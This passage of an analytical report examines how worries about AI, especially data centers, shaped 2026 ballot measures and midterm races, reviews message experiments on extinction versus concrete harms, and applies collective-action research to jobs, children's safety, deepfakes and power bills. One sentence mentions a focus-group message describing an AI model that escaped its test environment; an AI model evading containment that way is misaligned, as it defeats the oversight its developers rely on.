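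This selection may not explain the landslides, because towns without an organized opposition would probably have voted for restrictions too if somebody had put them on the ballot. The restricting side's 73 percent is close to the 76 percent of voters nationwide who told NBC they opposed a data center in their community. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. But real votes may run lower than poll answers, because some people who dislike data centers will not support a ban, and the petition towns may have been hostile enough to make up the difference.

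It is hard to tell from the local votes how much data centers matter to people. The United States has roughly 35,000 cities, towns and townships, and in most of them nobody gathered signatures, often because no company had proposed a data center there. In the places that voted, most people had come to the polls to choose a senator, a governor or a member of Congress. Once Ruth, the bookkeeper in Ohio, is in the booth to vote about grocery prices, it takes her only a few seconds to vote against a data center as well. Her vote is stronger evidence of her opinion than a poll answer, since most of the measures were binding, but it doesn't show that she would have made a special trip to cast it. Comparing the number of votes on each measure with the number of ballots cast in the same town would help, because people tend to leave a question blank when they have no interest in it.

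### Candidates who ran against data centers

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of the winners had campaigned against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Lundry adds that an August memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took hard-line stances on data centers in their platforms.

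Voters were turning against Republicans on almost everything that year, so these candidates might have won without the data center issue. The magazine Reason wrote that data centers had mattered a great deal, but that it was silly to attribute such lopsided results to a single issue.

Exit polls don't settle the question. CBS News found that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and CBS News (2026) found that Ohio's opponents of data centers voted for Brown. But Democrats were more opposed to begin with, at 87 percent compared with 62 percent of Republicans. Suppose an electorate had equal numbers of each and everyone voted for their own party. Opponents of data centers would still favor the Democrats by 58 to 42, because

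87 / (87 + 62) ≈ 0.58

and nobody would have changed a vote. CBS News also found that Republicans who opposed a data center in their area still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

Survey researchers argued in Talking Points Memo that the Democrats' victory and the rejection of data centers were related, and that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have hurt them. Their evidence includes an August poll of 1,000 adults in which 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. The poll shows that the issue might have moved some Republicans, but not that it did. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a poll, publicized by the campaign group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. But a party can lead on an issue simply because its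 existing supporters say they prefer it on that issue too.

The low figure of 3 percent doesn't rule out an effect either. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so 2.5 percent of Ohio's voters switching to Brown could account for his five-point win. An issue public of 3 percent could in theory decide such a race, but only if nearly all its members would otherwise have voted for Husted, and many of them were surely Democrats already.

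The main evidence against an effect concerns advertising. *Reason* cited an analysis posted on X which found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Just before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly, and some candidates had begun to talk about data centers less.

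Reason's explanation was that nearly all candidates had turned against data centers, so Democrats could not distinguish themselves by doing the same. Campaign reporting supports this. Brookings noted in August that candidates in both parties were increasingly running ads against data centers, and Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates rushing to distance themselves from projects that their own parties' leaders had courted. Reason's explanation also fits Krosnick's argument that an issue affects a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates. In Ohio's Senate race, however, Brown ran ads telling voters that he and his opponent differed on data centers.

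A second possible explanation, unrelated to voters' views, is that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to advertise on data centers. A Democrat in a safe district needs few ads of any kind, while one in a difficult district may try whatever message is in the news. Democrats who ran data center ads could then do worse on average even if the ads helped them. Reason doesn't report whether the analysis accounted for how Democratic each district already was. Unless it did, we can't tell much from the finding about whether the ads worked.

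A better test would compare towns within one state. If data centers changed votes in Ohio, Brown should have gained more over earlier elections in towns with a disputed project than in similar towns without one. He should also have gained more than other Democrats did in the towns with a disputed project.

### A vote about data centers or about being ignored

Some of the anger may have been about who makes the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the data centers themselves. In Real Clear Politics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, the pollster Buchanan said that people were "concerned about being listened to", and weren't voting because they were for or against data centers. Buchanan warned that if the Republican Party ignored this complaint, voters would wonder what else it was ignoring.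 In Wilmington, for example, residents turned out to overrule their council even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

Campaigns also tied data centers to prices. A Minnesota billboard for Jake Johnson, a Democratic candidate for Congress, read "We need lower prices, not data centers." Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida whom Mahoney interviewed, said that people raised utility bills and data centers almost every time organizers knocked on a door. Yet NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026) reported in late October that data centers were not a major priority for registered voters in five battleground states, including Iowa. People may complain about a nearby data center and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Organizers also hear from people who open the door and want to talk, and those people may not be typical of voters.

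Analysts who looked at the whole election disagreed about how much AI had mattered. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the publication Transformer (2026), concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer's view is the safer one given the evidence from exit polls and advertising, though a modest effect in a few states is quite possible.

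Politicians may respond to the election whether or not data centers changed any results, because a senator who believes that Husted lost because of them has a reason to act. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

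### Jobs, children and extinction

The November votes are much weaker evidence about the other worries, because no town had a comparable measure on AI replacing workers, chatbots for children or the development of AI that might cause human extinction. A town council can refuse to rezone land for a data center, but it has little power over what an AI company in San Francisco releases. The landslides against data centers are therefore not evidence that people care less about these other issues.

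Voters could express those worries only by choosing candidates. According to WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills. But a vote for a candidate reflects many issues, and the exit poll questions described above were about AI data centers, or AI and data centers together. They did not ask separately whether job losses or children's safety had influenced a vote. A future exit poll could ask this by listing several AI harms as separate items, preferably after a yes-or-no question like TrueDot's.

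The record of campaign groups is weak evidence of whether worry about extinction moved voters. Chow reported that well-funded groups in favor of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Transformer agreed that the industry's groups did poorly and added that groups campaigning for AI safety did well. Some of these safety groups care about extinction, but a group's record depends heavily on which candidates it backs. In a year like 2026, a group that supported more Democrats would have won more races even if no voter had heard of it. Safety groups also don't have to mention extinction in their ads, and a candidate they support may win by talking about electricity.

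Some people may have voted against data centers because they were worried about human extinction, since blocking a data center could slow AI development a little. The ballots didn't record reasons, so these votes can't be told apart from those of neighbors who were worried about their power bills or the noise of the cooling fans.

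## Experiments on what messages change

Election results can't show whether ads against data centers won votes, because campaigns chose where to run them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a message.

Polls have a similar weakness. If people who have read warnings about extinction are more worried than people who haven't, the warnings may have worried them, or worried people may seek out such warnings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. The effect of the message is then

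effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

and if the difference is too large for chance, the message caused it. The result is an average. It doesn't show what the message did to Ruth, the bookkeeper, because nobody can observe her answer both with the message and without it.

Most message tests also differ from real campaigns because people see the message once, hear no reply from the other side and answer questions a few minutes later. Any effect may be gone by election day, and a message that fails after one viewing might work after twenty.

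### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, all from the online panel Prolific.

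One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms to society or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

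The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of these would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, so an asterisk marks the results that remained significant after a correction for this.

| Rating | Experiment 1 (scale 1–5) | Experiment 2 (scale 1–10) | Experiment 3 (scale 1–5) | Experiment 3 (scale 1–10) |
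|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.25, as it would if one person in four moved up one step on the scale and everyone else stayed the same.

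The only sign of distraction is the estimate of −0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the estimate was +0.11 (P = 0.45). That P value implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent range from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction was probably slight. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, which fits Clearer Thinking's finding that people who worry more about one AI harm tend to worry more about the rest.

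The experiments come close to establishing that reading a few extinction headlines doesn't make people say they're much less worried about present harms. But people can give both kinds of harm high ratings, while newspapers and legislatures can attend to only so many issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result leaves open whether extinction warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi list petition signing and the importance of other social issues among the 19 outcomes they measured, but their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it provides no evidence on whether the headlines changed how important people found other issues or whether they acted.

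Five headlines are also very little exposure. At a Harvard event in March 2026, an audience spent about an hour on the case that advanced AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book making that case, gave a talk, and the moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

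There was no control group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the average rise is too high. The larger shift among newcomers is plausible, since they had heard fewer of the arguments. Nobody measured whether any attendees took action afterwards.

### From a message to a signature

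Better evidence on action comes from an experiment about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The experiment went as follows:

1. Some people, chosen at random, read a statement by an invented politician warning that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and a control group read nothing.
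2. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.
3. Everyone was asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org.
4. At the end of the survey, people who had chosen a petition got a link to the real one.

In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

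| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves, which a campaign that measured only policy support would have missed.

Across all the groups, almost 43 percent of people said they were willing to sign, but only about 3 percent of the sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had agreed. Part of the drop was due to the survey's design. The polling company did not allow the link to appear next to the question, so people reached it only at the end and then had to sign on another website. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether the pessimistic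 statement changed the number of actual signatures.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the researchers found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 750 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them was about 5 points. The survey would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if all of it had lasted, but half of it could have remained without being detected. The American election and the collapse of Germany's government also happened between the two surveys.

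### Extinction against jobs, children and the environment

Few experiments have compared extinction messages with messages about concrete harms, and fewer still have recorded what people did next. Social Change Lab, a British research group, wrote in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that almost no research existed on how to mobilize people around AI. It planned experiments that would measure actions such as signing a petition.

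*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and harm to relationships 38. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

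This is the best available evidence that extinction is a poor message for mobilizing people, but the index may not show how large the effects were. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the results. If the scores are proportional to each message's effect, and the environmental message raised willingness by 10 points, then the extinction message raised it by 1.4. If the environmental message raised it by only 2 points, the best and worst messages were less than 2 points apart.

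The trial's published signing rate of 26 percent combines people who read about every kind of harm. It shows that many people will sign a petition after reading about AI, but not that extinction produced fewer signatures than job loss. The funding proposal called for eight groups, which would put about 430 of the 3,467 participants in each. At that signing rate, two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The overall signing rate was much higher than the 3 percent in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because this trial's petition was easier to reach or asked for something more popular.

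The main US comparison, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), ranks messages by how likely people say they are to act on them, but doesn't test the messages' effects. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about extinction ranked last. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth.

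Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the theme's average a lot. A message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the result for extinction may also depend partly on the three sentences used. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a warning about jobs didn't make people more willing to sign.

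A trial of climate messages gives a reason to distrust any ranking based on what people expect to motivate them. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, ran a randomized trial of Facebook messages with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, reaching more than 350,000 users in three British cities. People had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions combined with pictures of climate damage worked best, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. The trial tested the tone of the messages, not their topic.

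Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised people's ratings of the danger, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply reject the message. The lack of a personal connection seems a better explanation, because people could accept the warning and still do nothing. Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and it may be easier to be angry about a data center that is taking local water than about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But people who were already inclined to act may also be quicker to anger, so the link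 doesn't prove that making people angry would make them act.

Environmental harm and higher electricity bills are different grievances, and none of these studies compares messages about bills with messages about extinction. Their published results also don't show which AI harm prompts the most donations or calls to officials.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who favors faster AI development, objects to this kind of research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he discusses what appears to be the Social Change Lab trial and criticizes groups that search for whatever message will turn people against AI. His criticism gives no reason to doubt the results, but it is a fair warning about how campaigners might use them. A message about water use can move more people than one about extinction even if water use is the smaller problem.

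Campaigners can raise more than one harm in the same message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions with dials. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), all the groups liked a case for safety guardrails that began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophe. These were focus groups without random assignment, so they can't show whether the order mattered or whether the ending made the message more appealing.

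### Videos that raised support for Democrats

Political firms test far more messages than academics do. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose Research ran survey experiments on over a thousand videos styled like social media and influencer posts, measuring how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist economic message about AI increased support more than videos on other topics, but the firm did not report the size of the difference in its summary.

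The AI videos may have done well partly because they promised more. One sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. It promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, along with income protection up to $250,000, health care without premiums and protection against losing a home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Many voters would presumably like that plan if it never mentioned AI. Random assignment can show that a video worked, but not which part of it did, and nobody randomly assigned topics to the people who made the videos. Showing another group the same plan with "layoffs" in place of "AI" would separate the effect of mentioning AI from the effect of the promises.

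ITIF called the whole report a Democratic messaging document and objected most strongly to the 75 percent figure, arguing that it has no credible basis and that Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation". This is a serious objection to using the script. It also affects how much the test can predict, because viewers heard no reply. In a campaign, a Republican opponent could attack the number, and some people it had persuaded might change their minds.

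The objection is much weaker against the finding that AI videos raised support for Democrats. A firm that advises a party needs to know which ads work, and slanted poll questions about tech profits don't change the result of a separate video experiment. Blue Rose's choice of what to publish is more suspect, since a striking result about AI attracts clients.

These tests measured support for a party, so they don't show whether the videos made anyone more worried about AI or more likely to call it a priority. They do suggest that talking about AI can help a candidate who connects it to the economy, even though Blue Rose ranked AI only 29th among 39 issues.

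### How firm is the opposition to data centers?

According to Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), opposition to data centers rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts". The main evidence is a May 2026 survey of 1,010 registered voters, who heard that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. Afterwards, 37 percent said they were more supportive of data centers and 6 percent said they were less supportive, a net shift of 31 points.

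Everyone heard the statement, so this was not a randomized test, and the 31 points come from people's own reports of how their views had changed. Asking whether "knowing this information" changed their view presents the claim as a fact and encourages people to say yes, much as TrueDot's direct question about influence on votes did. Support did not necessarily rise by 31 points, because some of the 37 percent may have supported data centers already, and others may have gone from strong opposition to mild opposition. More than half reported no change or were not sure.

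Every favorable statement in the survey produced a net shift of 22 to 37 points. Even the warning that the Chinese government could get access to family photos if America did not build data centers produced a shift of 24. Since such different arguments all had this effect, part of it probably comes from how the survey asks about them.

Later in the questionnaire, judging by the question numbers, the same voters chose between two priorities. Forty-eight percent wanted the country to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas, while 28 percent wanted to make building in the United States easier. That 20-point gap was up from 10 points in February. These don't look like the answers of voters whose opposition had just fallen sharply, although a person can feel better about data centers and still put local concerns first.

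Some opponents of data centers may still change their minds. Only 9 percent of voters had definitely heard that technology companies had signed the White House pledge on electricity costs, so many were judging data centers without knowing what the companies had promised. A proper test would show a random half of the sample the water statement and an opponent's reply, then ask everyone the same question about a local data center a month later. Until somebody runs that test, the landslides in November's local votes are better evidence of how firm the opposition is, at least in places with an active dispute.

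Fear of job loss seemed harder to shift. Sixty percent of the voters in the Rainey Center's survey thought AI would destroy jobs and 19 percent thought it would create them. The pollster then told them, one at a time, that AI would create new work, that unemployment had stayed at around 4 percent, and that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. These rebuttals reduced the margin somewhat but did not reverse it. After the questions about AI and jobs, 59 percent of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities, compared with 57 percent at the start.

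## From worry to organised action, grievance by grievance

One person can sign a petition in a minute, but stopping a data center or winning a clause in a union contract takes many people months, and each of them has a reason to leave the work to the others. If Ruth's neighbors persuade regulators to make a data center pay for its own power lines, Ruth's electricity bill falls whether or not she attended the hearings. The economist Mancur Olson made this free-rider problem famous in the 1960s. It is worst for extinction, because everyone alive would benefit from preventing it, including people who did nothing.

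Some people act anyway, and psychologists and sociologists have spent decades studying who they are and what moves them.

### Injustice, efficacy and identity

Much of what psychologists know about collective action, such as protest on behalf of a group, comes from *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, a synthesis of 182 samples by van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008). It examines how closely such action is associated with injustice, efficacy and identity. Injustice is the sense that one's group is treated unfairly. Efficacy is the belief that the group can change this by acting together. Identity is how strongly a person feels part of the group, or of a movement on its behalf.

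| Correlation with collective action | All samples | Grievance about an event or decision | Lasting disadvantage in society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If half the people in a town felt unfairly treated and half protested, a correlation of 0.35 between the two would mean that about 67 percent of those who felt unfairly treated protested, compared with about 33 percent of the rest. Real protests attract far fewer people, but the example gives a rough idea of the scale: the feeling matters a good deal, though many people who have it don't protest.

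Injustice and efficacy predict action better when the grievance concerns a particular event or decision. In 2008, van Zomeren and colleagues gave the example of residents who discover plans for a wind farm in their backyard, a situation similar to learning of plans for a nearby data center. Anger and resentment also predicted action better (a correlation of 0.49) than the judgment that a situation was unfair (0.34). This fits Social Change Lab's finding that anger was the only emotion that predicted action over AI.

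Identity works partly through the other two. People who identify with a group are more likely to think its treatment unfair and more likely to think it can win. In the 27 samples that measured all three, the estimates give identity a total effect of

0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34

where 0.21 is the direct effect, the middle term is the part that goes through injustice and the last term is the part that goes through efficacy. More than a third of the total is indirect. An organizer who starts with a group that people already belong to, such as a union or a church, therefore gets some of the anger and confidence along with the members.

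All three predict what people intend to do better than what they do. The correlations were 0.36 to 0.37 for intentions and only 0.21 to 0.30 for behavior, which included people's own reports of what they had done. Differences in method between the studies may explain part of this drop, since the drop became statistically uncertain once van Zomeren and colleagues allowed for those differences. The drop was much steeper in Battiston and colleagues' experiment on AI, where 43 percent agreed to sign a petition and about 3 percent signed.

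Pollsters ask about worry far more often than about readiness to act. Records of what people have done include national counts for data centers, but for the other harms they are mostly individual cases.

### Sudden threats and quiet towns

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Edward Walsh found that antinuclear activity in the surrounding region rose strongly afterwards, and he called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance". It gave nearby residents who had not protested before a reason to do so. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists from four local protest groups that formed after the accident and found two different routes into activism. In two of the communities, people were less likely to join through social networks they already had, so a shock can apparently bring in people whom friends would not have recruited.

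But the same shock can produce a mass movement in one country and almost nothing in another. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), Koopmans and Duyvendak used one national newspaper in each of four countries to count protests before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Protest surged in Germany. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but not significantly more protesters, and nothing changed in the Netherlands. Germans in Saarbrücken demonstrated against a French nuclear power station at Cattenom, which nobody in France was challenging.

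Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to politics and organization. Germany already had a vigorous campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the disaster. One of the country's main parties supported the campaign. In France, all the major parties supported nuclear power. The Dutch government, with an election approaching, postponed its decision on new plants, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

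The comparison is imperfect because Germany received more radiation on average than France or the Netherlands over the following year. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could have known this in the first weeks. Switzerland is a better comparison because its radiation levels were in the same middle range as Germany's, and it reacted less.

These studies start from a disaster, whereas Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet started from places with a reason to protest and checked whether people did. Between 2006 and 2011 they studied 20 American communities that companies had chosen for large energy projects with significant environmental risks. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, reports that only one of the 20 produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived and tame. That community had 24 of the 28 protests. Almost a third of the communities came to welcome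 the projects as a source of jobs.

*Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), by two sociologists, is partly a criticism of their own field. Researchers who study only famous movements will always find some threat behind them, and will miss the threats that moved nobody to act. McAdam thinks a threat leads to a movement only if people come to agree that it threatens them and have a group through which to act. Creating such a group from scratch is hard, so successful movements usually take over an existing one, as civil rights leaders did with Black churches. Even then, the leaders had to persuade congregations that protest was part of a church's purpose.

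An older experiment by William Gamson and colleagues, which McAdam recounts, shows how much a ready-made group matters. They recruited 33 groups of strangers for a paid discussion, which turned out to be an oil company's crude attempt to get statements against a gas station owner. The trick was obvious by the end, but slightly fewer than half the groups resisted.

Other sociologists give threats more weight. Almeida (2019) lists a growing body of research since the late 1990s that treats threats and worsening conditions as primary causes of attempts to mobilize. The two positions are compatible, because threats may cause a large share of protests even if most threats lead to no protest.

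### Where people can contest each harm

The worries about AI differ a great deal in how easily people could organize around them.

| Worry | Who is hurt | Whom people can blame | Where people can contest a decision | What would count as winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Workers, usually a few at a time, and graduates whom nobody hires | Employers and AI companies | Contract talks, legislatures | A contract clause, a job guarantee, income support |
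| Children's safety | Particular children and their parents | The company that runs the chatbot | Courts, school boards, legislatures | Damages, an age limit, a safer product |
| Deepfakes | Scam victims, girls and women in fake nude images, candidates | Often someone anonymous, and the websites that spread the fakes | Police, courts, legislatures | Removal of the image, a conviction, a new law |
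| Electricity bills | Customers across a whole grid, and neighbors of the site | A developer, a utility, a council | Zoning boards, utility regulators, ballots, recalls | No data center, or one that pays its own costs |
| Extinction | Everyone, at an unknown time | A few AI companies and the governments that permit their work | National legislatures and treaty talks | Enforced limits on advanced AI |

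### Job loss

A shared occupation is a good starting point for organised action. In van Zomeren and colleagues' meta-analysis, felt injustice correlated most strongly with action in groups such as nurses, farmers, factory workers and students (0.46), although the difference from other groups shrank once they accounted for age and method.

The clearest examples come from Hollywood. In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers struck for 148 days. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given was generated by AI. Actors struck for 118 days the same year, and video game performers struck for more than ten months from July 2024, mainly over AI. Strikers give up pay, so a strike is far stronger evidence of worry than a survey answer, but not everyone who struck in 2023 did so because of AI. The writers also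 wanted higher pay and larger writing staffs.

These workers had a union, a short list of employers and a contract about to expire. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. If software takes over the invoices at Ruth's plumbing supplier, the owner may not replace the other bookkeeper when she retires. No one would announce a decision that Ruth could oppose, and if she later lost her own job, she would no longer be at the workplace where she might have organized.

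Research on protest suggests that people who feel their group is worse off than others are more likely to act together, while people who feel worse off as individuals are less likely to, and their well-being suffers. The workers in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups treated losing a job to AI as a personal misfortune, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An organizer would have to persuade them that bookkeepers, or workers in general, were losing jobs as a group, and that somebody had chosen this.

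Unions also act in support of data centers. Members of the building trades often come to packed council meetings to answer complaints about the projects, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). Their leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. A campaign against AI on behalf of workers would therefore face organized workers who want the construction jobs. Those workers benefit immediately, while the harm to bookkeepers is mostly a forecast.

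### Children's safety

Parents have acted mainly through lawsuits. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's death. Garcia and the 16-year-old's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and in October Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change.

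A lawsuit largely avoids the free-rider problem, because one family can sue with the help of a lawyer and receives the damages if it wins. A court can also force a company to hand over documents, which a petition can't do. But a family must already have suffered serious harm to sue. Most worried parents have no case, because they only fear what a chatbot might say to their child.

Those parents do have what McAdam considers most useful, a group that already exists. Schools have parents' associations with meetings, mailing lists and officers, and their members already see protecting children as part of the purpose. Parents also know which company to blame for a chatbot, and that company can change it within weeks. By van Zomeren and colleagues' three conditions, children's safety should be one of the easiest AI worries to organise around. But a small number of bereaved families took the best-known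 actions, and a few lawsuits don't show how many parents would turn up to a meeting.

### Deepfakes

Victims of fraud are badly placed to organize. They live far apart, many are ashamed, and the criminal may be in another country under a false name. A grandfather who was tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money has no meeting where he could confront the people responsible. He can find his bank more easily, but the bank didn't clone the voice.

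Victims of sexual deepfakes often attend the same school as the culprit. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make fake nude images of her. She and her mother campaigned for what became the Take It Down Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 409 votes to 2 and President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

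Congress acted here without a mass movement. A few families had a story that was hard to dismiss and a narrow demand, and large technology companies supported the bill. Civil liberties groups objected that people could misuse the removal rules to censor lawful material. The case suggests that the amount of protest a worry produces does not reliably predict whether legislators will act on it. However, the case is a poor model for demands that would cost AI companies a great deal.

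### Electricity bills and data centers

Action against data centers is the best documented. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the political risks to these projects, counted at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Its count rose to 396 groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later (Fortune, 2026). By then there were groups in 49 states, and people had signed almost as many petitions in one quarter as in the second half of 2025, according to the firm's *Q1 2026* (2026).

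The same quarter had at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion. In the second quarter the number fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The drop does not necessarily mean that opposition weakened. Some governments had begun to restrict data centers before anybody proposed one, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) noted in September, and a count of blocked projects leaves out those that developers never proposed because a county was hostile. New York's governor had ordered a one-year ban on large data centers, and Maine's legislature had come within one House vote of a statewide ban.

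Readers have several reasons to be cautious about these counts. Data Center Watch sells detailed reports on political risk, so it benefits from large numbers. Some of the growth in the number of groups may come from better searching. "Blocked or delayed" also combines victories with postponements. In the first report, $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked and the rest only delayed.

A local refusal is not always final either. In September 2025, four of the five board members in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a $7 billion data center project by OpenAI, Oracle and a developer (Lord, 2026, *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach*). The developer sued and the township settled. A Senate candidate held a rally in front of the site in the summer of 2026, two months after the companies broke ground (Keith, 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party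 lines*).

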